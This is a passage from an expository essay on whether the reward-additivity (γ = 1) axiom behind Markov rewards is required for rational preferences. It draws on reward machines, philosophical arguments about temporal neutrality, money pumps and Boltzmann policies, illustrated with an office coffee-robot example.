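| Goal | γ = 1, no record | Some γ(t), no record | Record that makes γ = 1 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many coffees as possible | Yes | Yes | None |
| At least one coffee | No | Yes | Whether there has been a coffee |
| One coffee, no spills | No | No | Whether there has been a coffee |
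| Coffee on request | No | No | Whether a request is waiting |
| Always the same direction | No | No | The direction so far, and whether it has changed |
| Coffees, discounted by 0.9 a step | No | Yes | The number of steps so far |
| Square root of the number of coffees | No | No | The number of coffees so far |

The last two records can grow without limit, so no reward machine can hold them. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), these machines can express only rewards that depend on which of finitely many patterns the history fits, and a finite-state device must be able to recognize each pattern. They therefore cannot count how often the agent has reached a state.

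The stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state is a number, so it avoids this limit. They apply it to an agent that should collect exactly three apples. The stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and the utility is minus the stock's distance from zero. Each of the first three apples therefore earns 1, and each later apple earns −1. Starting the same agent at −2 makes it collect two apples, so the designer doesn't need to train a new agent for each target. Adding stock also repairs many risk-sensitive goals, including the square root in the table.

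For combined goals, Pitis needs one extra number per goal to track the product of that goal's discount factors so far. In the work-and-play example, playing once reduces the weight on play to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working forever after that is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing once more before working forever is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan and works.

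### What is left if the record can hold everything?

Suppose each transition includes the full history before it. The history-dependent reward from the first section then depends only on the current transition, and the value of a history is the plain sum of these rewards. Every preference that satisfies the four standard axioms, including those of the hyperbolic agent and the manager with γ = 0.9, therefore has an additive reward. So the fifth axiom seems to exclude nothing, and γ = 1 seems to always fit.

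This objection is correct if the axiom is supposed to sort goals into acceptable and unacceptable regardless of how we describe transitions. But the axiom still tests a goal and a description together. If γ = 1 fits, the transitions record everything about the past that affects what the next step adds. One bit is enough for the employer who wants one coffee and no spills, but a complete record for the robot with three transitions has to distinguish 29,524 pasts by the tenth step. Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards based on the whole history may be hard to learn.

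Requiring γ = 1 often makes the record longer, because a discount factor below 1 can replace part of it. The at-least-once goal needs no record if γ(f) = 0, but needs one bit if γ = 1. The manager with utility 1 − exp(−x) needs no record if each coffee can reduce the weight on what follows, but needs the running total if γ = 1.

Pitis (2019) describes a way to find a record that is sufficient for consistent planning. The method treats two histories as the same if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after both. The exponential manager's ranking of future rewards never depends on past ones, so the method gives a record with no running total, and the manager's preferences still violate the axiom at γ = 1. The method can also require infinitely many records, even when the environment has finitely many states.

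The freedom to choose a record also makes the discount factor harder to interpret. Pitis notes in the 2023 paper that the repair for combined goals leaves the combined discount factor undetermined, because the extra numbers in the state can compensate for any choice of discount factor. If γ = 1 fits an agent's preferences, an observer can't conclude that the agent is patient without also knowing that the transitions don't contain dates or anything equivalent.

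In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues warn that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and that designers should ask whether this is appropriate. The warning applies differently to the fifth axiom than to the other four, because a designer whose goal violates only the fifth can keep the goal and change the transitions. Recording past steps can't repair a goal that violates completeness or independence, because each history already contains its own past.

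### Sequences that can't happen

Adding memory creates a problem because the axiom covers every sequence of transitions, and most sequences are impossible once transitions carry records. Let f₀ be a coffee with no earlier coffee on record and f₁ a coffee with at least one. For the employer who wants one coffee, r(f₀) = 1 and r(f₁) = 0. Under the γ = 1 axiom, f₀f₀ is then worth 2, even though two coffees can't both be the first. Similarly, a robot could earn any total in a sequence where it repeatedly enters the mailroom without leaving, which is also impossible.

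Pitis's reply to Meyer and Epstein applies here too, so the employer doesn't need an opinion about f₀f₀. We could still set the value of every impossible sequence to the sum of its rewards. This wouldn't affect any choice the robot can face, but the axiom would then hold partly because the designer chose those values, so it would no longer be a test of what the employer wants.

Alternatively, we could apply the axiom only to possible histories. Suppose every possible history must start with a blank record. For A and t·A both to be possible, A must be able to start with either a blank record or the record t leaves. If the record holds the complete history, only the empty history meets both conditions, so every preference satisfies the axiom trivially.

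With smaller records, the restricted axiom can be too weak. Suppose the manager with utility √x records only whether there has been a coffee. In an office without spills, waiting is the only thing that leaves a record of no coffee unchanged, and this manager is indifferent to which history a wait delays. The preferences therefore satisfy the restricted axiom, but no reward based on this record produces them with γ = 1, because the third coffee adds less utility than the second and the record is the same for both.

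The framework of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh avoids both problems by letting histories start in any state. The manager would have to value histories that start with at least one coffee already on record, and no single set of values would work, because the value of the next coffee depends on how many there have been. Testing the axiom can then reveal that the record is too small without asking the manager about two first coffees. However, the framework requires the agent to compare histories that start from different pasts, a comparison it may never face in practice.

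Bowling and colleagues suggest their own variant in an appendix, though they don't write it out. It would require the fifth axiom to hold only for transitions that carry the state of some finite-state machine. On the most natural reading, a goal passes if at least one such machine works. Coffee on request, one coffee without spills, and always going in the same direction would all pass. The square root of the number of coffees would not, since each additional coffee changes the manager's attitude to later gambles and a finite machine can count only up to some limit. But if a task has a known maximum length, there are only finitely many possible pasts, so some machine can record them all. Every goal that satisfies the four standard axioms then passes, and goals differ only in how large a machine they need.

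## Must a rational agent satisfy the axiom?

A designer can often repair a goal that violates the γ = 1 axiom by recording more of the past, but this doesn't show whether the goal was irrational. The best-known reason to think it was is time neutrality, which many philosophers consider part of rationality. Time neutrality supports indifference to pure delay but gives no reason to add up rewards, and the axiom requires both.

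### Arguments for ignoring dates

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person cares equally about every part of their own life. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, quotes his principle: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Sidgwick allowed exceptions for reasons other than the date itself. He thought that a week ten years from now may matter more than a week now if you will be better able to enjoy it, and that it can be reasonable to prefer a present good because it is more certain.

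Brink discusses a traditional reason for this view, which is that the person who makes a sacrifice is later compensated for it. Someone who puts up with the dentist now, for example, avoids toothache later. This reason applies only within one life, because if one generation saves so that the next can be richer, the savers get nothing back.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) rejects utilitarianism but agrees with Sidgwick that individuals should not discount their own future. According to *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, this is a rare point of agreement between leading Kantian and utilitarian philosophers. Rawls thinks that people who discount their own future fail to see all moments as equally parts of one life.

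Rawls needs a different argument for treating generations equally. He imagines people who choose principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. If people today can give less weight to future people, those future people can give less weight to them with equal justification. This assumes that every generation gives less weight to generations further from its own. A society that applied γ = 0.9 from a fixed starting date would avoid the conflict, since all generations would agree that earlier ones count for more. But people who didn't know their generation would still have no reason to favor the earliest one.

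In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) also considers many people, asking how much a community that lasts forever should save. He calls discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". He also argues that a discount rate, if there is one, should be constant, because later generations would otherwise disagree with us about how to weigh their own future. Strotz later made much the same argument about one person's plans. Any constant rate avoids such disagreement, so Ramsey needed the ethical claim to justify a rate of zero.

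A discount rate of zero can require very high saving. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300, which he admits is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Rawls accepts that discounting can make a utilitarian savings rule less harsh, but he thinks that adding a discount for this purpose is ad hoc and that the need for it shows the rule was wrong.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, considers the simplest argument for neutrality, that a pain doesn't hurt any less because it comes later. Parfit calls this by far the best objection to caring more about the near future. But a pain doesn't hurt any less because it is someone else's, either, so purely self-interested people can't use this argument against those who neglect their own distant future. Only people who are impartial between persons as well as times can use it, whereas the argument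 from compensation works only within one life.

### What neutrality leaves open

None of these arguments shows that the value of a life, or of a history, is a sum. Sidgwick applied his principle to a person's good "conceived as a mathematical whole", with parts at different moments. Ramsey listed as a simplifying assumption that enjoyments and sacrifices at different times "can be calculated independently and added". Both assumed addition and asked how to weight the different times.

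For the office robot, if a wait adds nothing good or bad, neutrality implies that w·A is exactly as good as A, so the γ = 1 condition holds for waits. But the axiom also requires a coffee to add the same amount to every history, and neutrality doesn't imply that.

The table shows how many utilities an agent can still choose freely for histories of one to ten steps, with u(ε) = 0.

| What the agent satisfies, besides the four standard axioms | Free utilities |
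|---|---|
| Nothing further | 88,572 |
| Waits never affect value | 2,046 |
| Neither waits nor order affect value | 65 |
| γ = 1 axiom, with r(w) = 0 | 2 |

If waits don't matter, only the sequence of coffees and spills does, and there are 2,046 possible sequences. If order doesn't matter either, only the number of each does, which leaves 65 combinations. Even the strictest neutrality about time can't reduce the number further. To get from 65 to 2, the agent must also be risk neutral about its total reward and value every coffee equally.

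### Discounting as a chance of ending

Someone who is neutral about time can still prefer earlier rewards if later ones may never come. Suppose the office might close for good after any step, and the probability that it stays open is γ. The robot certainly gets its first step, gets its second with probability γ and its third with probability γ². Its expected total reward, without any discounting, is

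r(t₁) + γ r(t₂) + γ² r(t₃).

This is the discounted sum from the first section. A discount factor of γ is therefore equivalent to γ = 1 with a probability of 1 − γ that everything ends after each step. If that probability varies by step, it is 1 − γ(t) after step t.

Suppose the office has a 10% chance of closing during a wait. A manager who doesn't discount then prefers to put the wait before two coffees rather than ten, as the manager with γ(w) = 0.9 does. The manager who doesn't discount still satisfies the γ = 1 axiom, because the axiom compares w·g with w·m, whereas the wait here leads to either 0.9 w·g + 0.1 w or 0.9 w·m + 0.1 w.

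An observer can tell the two managers apart by guaranteeing that the office will stay open. The break-even weight then becomes ½ for the manager who was worried about closure and stays at about 0.526 for the one who discounts.

Brink regards discounting for the risk of death as an application of neutrality. I am less likely to be alive in 2030 than in 2020, so a plan for 2030 should count for less even if I care equally about both years. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh likewise treat the probability of termination as a property of the environment rather than of the agent's preferences.

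The reply justifies only as much discounting as there is risk. People who defend γ = 0.9 a year on these grounds must believe they have a one in ten chance of dying every year. The equivalence between discounting and risk also depends on adding up rewards. For the manager with utility 1 − exp(−x), a coffee that comes with probability 0.9 is worth 0.57, while a reward discounted from 1 to 0.9 is worth 0.59.

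Ramsey thought the most serious omission from his theory was the possibility of wars and earthquakes that destroy a community's savings. Such disasters may leave behind people who need those savings more than ever, so the risk of them is no reason to give those people's welfare less weight.

Uncertainty about the risk can make a neutral agent look like a hyperbolic one. Suppose the office is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50% chance of closing after each step. The probability that it is still open after k steps is ½(1 + 0.5ᵏ), which is 0.75 after one step and 0.625 after two. The manager prefers a reward of 8 now to a reward of 10 one step later, because the later reward has an expected value of 7.5. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, their expected values are 6 and 6.25, so the manager prefers the 10.

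This manager doesn't switch back, unlike the hyperbolic agent that restarts its weights. If the office survives the first step, the probability that it is safe rises to two-thirds. Its probability of surviving one more step is then 0.83, so the 10 is worth 8.3 and the manager still prefers it to the 8.

### Can nearness matter in itself?

Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about his nearer future simply because it is nearer. He knows all the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret this attitude. When he postpones a pain knowing that this will make it worse, he is weighing how bad each pain is against how soon it will come.

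David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. Callender (2022) explains in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that, in the tradition following Hume, we can criticize preferences only when they are inconsistent with each other. Proximus might pass this test, because a constant discount factor never makes him change his plans. According to Callender, philosophers commonly dismiss discounting the future as irrational, while economists accept it if it is exponential.

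Parfit also challenges temporal neutrality with a case about the past. You wake up in a hospital and can't remember whether you have had your operation. Either you suffered for ten hours yesterday, or you will suffer for one hour later today. Most people would hope for the ten hours yesterday, and most would say that this isn't irrational. An agent that satisfies the γ = 1 axiom and counts each hour of pain as −1 would hope for the one hour today, since −1 is better than −10.

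A discount factor can't produce the common reaction, because it gives a fixed ranking of whole histories. Before either operation, most people would choose the single hour of pain, so their ranking changes as the ten hours move into the past. Parfit points out that prisoners also dread torture they know to be inevitable, which counts against the explanation that we care less about past pain because we can't affect it.

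He concludes that anyone who finds the preference about the past defensible can't object to Proximus on the grounds that timing never matters. This argument challenges people who accept one bias and reject the other, but someone who rejects both can ignore it. It also gives no reason to care more about what is near.

### Rising and declining lives

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and improves until it ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and declines into a miserable old age. He supposes that both lives contain the same momentary amounts of well-being in a different order. Velleman thinks most people would still consider the life that improves better.

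This conflicts with the γ = 1 axiom, which makes order irrelevant. It also conflicts with the general axiom. Let d be a disaster with a reward of −1 and v a victory with a reward of 1. Then

u(dv) = −1 + γ(d) and u(vd) = 1 − γ(v).

For dv to be better, γ(d) + γ(v) would have to be greater than 2, which is impossible if neither factor can be above 1. Under that limit, dv cannot be better whatever the sizes of the disaster and the victory. When every event is good, a preference for improvement can fit the general axiom, but only if the discount factor varies between events. Suppose a small success is worth 1 with a factor of 1, and a large one is worth 2 with a factor of 0.4. The small success followed by the large one is then worth 3, and the reverse order is worth 2.4.

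Velleman's example is a stronger objection to adding up the value of each period of a life than to temporal neutrality. Brink argues that if an upward trend makes a life better, someone with equal concern for all parts of that life should want the trend. Such a person prefers later victories because of what those victories contribute to the whole life, not because the early years matter less to them. Brink doesn't defend the claim that upward trends are valuable, but he considers it coherent.

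Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, asks what would explain the importance of an upward trend. One possibility is that a victory is a better moment if it comes after a disaster. A designer could record whether a disaster has occurred and give a later victory a reward of 1.5, and γ = 1 would then fit a preference for the upward trend. But the two lives would no longer contain equal amounts of momentary well-being, the assumption that made the example interesting. If order matters even when the moments are equally good, the designer can still use these rewards, but they no longer measure how good each moment is.

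A book chapter with the same title as Velleman's article, *Well-Being and Time*, defends the opposite view. It holds that we should judge a life by adding up the good and subtracting the bad, and that narrative matters only when it affects experience. Even on this view, transitions must describe the experience in enough detail to distinguish a dinner that someone has looked forward to for a week from the same dinner as a surprise.

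In 1993, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that people choosing between sequences of events often prefer those that improve over time, even if they would want any one of the events sooner on its own. This doesn't show that people are right to have that preference.

It is also unclear what such people value. On his tenth birthday, Parfit decided that he would always eat the marzipan on his cake last, and he explains such choices by our wish to keep pleasures ahead of us and get pains behind us. Anticipation can hide a bias toward the near. Suppose a treatment would hurt half as much if it were delayed a year, and the patient also cares half as much about events a year away. The later pain counts for only a quarter as much as the pain today, but the patient may still choose the treatment today to avoid a year of dread.

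### Money pumps

Another way to argue for a requirement of rationality is to show that anyone who violates it will pay money and get nothing in return. According to Callender, this kind of argument made exponential discounting a norm in economics. Paul Samuelson introduced the standard model in 1937 but explicitly declined to recommend it as a norm. It became one after Strotz showed in 1955 that other discount functions can lead to preference reversals that someone could exploit.

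Violating the γ = 1 axiom doesn't by itself expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave it with its original lottery and less money. Suppose the agent satisfies the four standard axioms, remembers its past and evaluates whole histories, including every payment it makes. It accepts a trade only if the trade raises the expected utility of its whole history, so after any number of trades, its expected utility is at least as high as if it had refused them all. It may have bad luck, but it can't be money-pumped.

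Suppose someone wants at least one coffee and faces an even chance of one coffee or none. The mixture is worth ½ if an extra coffee is placed before the history that already has one, and 1 if it is placed before the empty history. The person would pay 0.4 to move the extra coffee to the empty history, which violates the γ = 1 axiom but leaves them better off by 0.1. They would not then pay a trader to move it back.

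The economist Mark Machina made the related point in 1989 that agents that violate independence can avoid inconsistent choices if they take account of the risks they have already run. In his example, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss she doesn't want to toss again, because the child who lost has already had a fair chance.

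In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory. But even if he is right, such arguments can't support temporal γ-indifference, because any agent that obeys the four standard axioms is already safe from money pumps.

That conclusion changes if the agent forgets. The manager with square-root utility prefers four certain coffees to an even chance of ten or none, but prefers the gamble after nine coffees. Suppose this manager expects nine coffees and then another four, and subtracts any payments from utility. The gamble is better by about 0.07, so the manager pays 0.05 to exchange the four coffees for it. After receiving and forgetting the nine coffees, the manager prefers the four coffees again and pays another 0.05 to switch back. The manager then has the original four coffees and has lost 0.1 in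 utility.

A forgetful agent therefore has a reason to have memoryless preferences, so that its ranking of the future doesn't depend on what it has forgotten. This doesn't favor γ = 1, because memorylessness allows any positive discount factor.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness differently. They find it reasonable that a state containing everything needed to predict the future should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But prediction and evaluation can require different information. For example, having already drunk a coffee may determine whether someone wants another, even if it has no effect on whether the coffee machine will work.

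### Rationality, representation and design

The claim that an agent should satisfy the axiom might mean that violating it is irrational, but the arguments above don't show this. Time neutrality covers only pure delays, and money pumps don't work against agents that remember their past and satisfy the four standard axioms. The employer who wants one coffee and no spills has an unusual reward function, but that goal isn't unreasonable.

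A second meaning is that the goal must satisfy the axiom for a Markov reward to express that goal. Bowling and colleagues prove this claim, with γ(t) between 0 and 1. They list only the four standard axioms under the heading of rationality and introduce the fifth to ensure that a Markov reward exists. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they describe all the axioms as properties of rational preferences.

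Psychologists have documented many ways in which people violate expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that people can act irrationally in pursuit of a goal that they could state rationally. This may be a fair answer when someone makes a mistake about probabilities, but it doesn't help with a goal that violates only the fifth axiom, because the person who wants just one coffee hasn't made a mistake.

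It also matters which axiom a goal violates. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses either 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They attribute this to a violation of the fifth axiom and propose to fix it by adding information to the state.

But a penalty on variance also violates independence. Suppose the agent subtracts three times the variance from its average total. It prefers a guaranteed total of 2 to a guaranteed total of 1. If we mix each option evenly with a total of 1, the first is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and the second is still worth 1, so the preference reverses. More memory can help the agent carry out its plan in this task, but it can't make this ranking of lotteries satisfy independence.

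Abel and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on the dogmas of reinforcement learning, say by contrast that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals. It does exclude the variance penalty, but the manager who ranks histories by the square root of the number of coffees is also risk averse, yet satisfies independence and violates only the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues' detailed objections concern only completeness and independence. They recommend that researchers learn what each axiom excludes and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

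The remaining possibility is that the axiom is a convenient design choice. Abel and Ho (2026) come close to this view by comparing rewards to a language. In their comparison, rewards have no meaning until we decide how they combine and which preferences they stand for, much as a logician must decide which rules of inference to accept. The Markov Reward Theorem then describes what one such language can express. Abel and Ho call the assumption that connects preferences between policies to preferences between histories "just one choice".

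Markov rewards may be worth using even if they can't express every goal. Abel and Ho note that much of the interest in them comes from how well they work with planning and learning algorithms. A designer might accept the γ = 1 axiom because plain sums are easy to compute and combine, without thinking that every reasonable goal has to take that form.

### Where independence applies

In a 2026 paper on Boltzmann policies, Pitis questions how widely the standard axioms should apply. A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. If action a has value Q(a), its probability is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where a larger β makes the agent more likely to choose the best action. Many learning algorithms give such an agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The value of a decision then exceeds the average value of the actions, which seems to violate independence.

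Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. Independence applies to lotteries that the environment imposes on an agent with a fixed, deterministic plan. When the agent itself chooses between actions, other axioms apply. One of them says that the relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. Together with a condition that links the probability of an action to what the agent would lose without it, and the requirement that better options are more likely and never make a decision worse, this gives the decision a value of

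(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)).

For two actions that are each worth 1, with β = 1, the value is 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69. If a coin made the same selection, the value would be 1. The agent is willing to give up to the difference, log 2 ≈ 0.69, to make the choice itself. Pitis considers whether an agent should value making the choice itself to be a design decision.

Temporal γ-indifference depends on the same distinction. Suppose a manager who adds up coffees must put one extra coffee before either a history with ten coffees or a history with two. If a fair coin then decides which history happens, the manager is indifferent about where the extra coffee goes. If the manager chooses the history instead, the best available total is 11 when the extra coffee goes before the ten and 10 when it goes before the two, so the manager prefers to put it before the ten. This preference doesn't violate the axiom, which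 covers only selections made by chance.

A bonus for choice can also be a reason not to use γ = 1. Suppose an agent chooses forever between two equally good actions that earn nothing. Each choice adds (log 2)/β, so without discounting the total grows without limit. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the total is about 6.9. Pitis's main theorem assumes every discount factor is below 1, and the extension to larger factors requires that the distant future eventually stops mattering.
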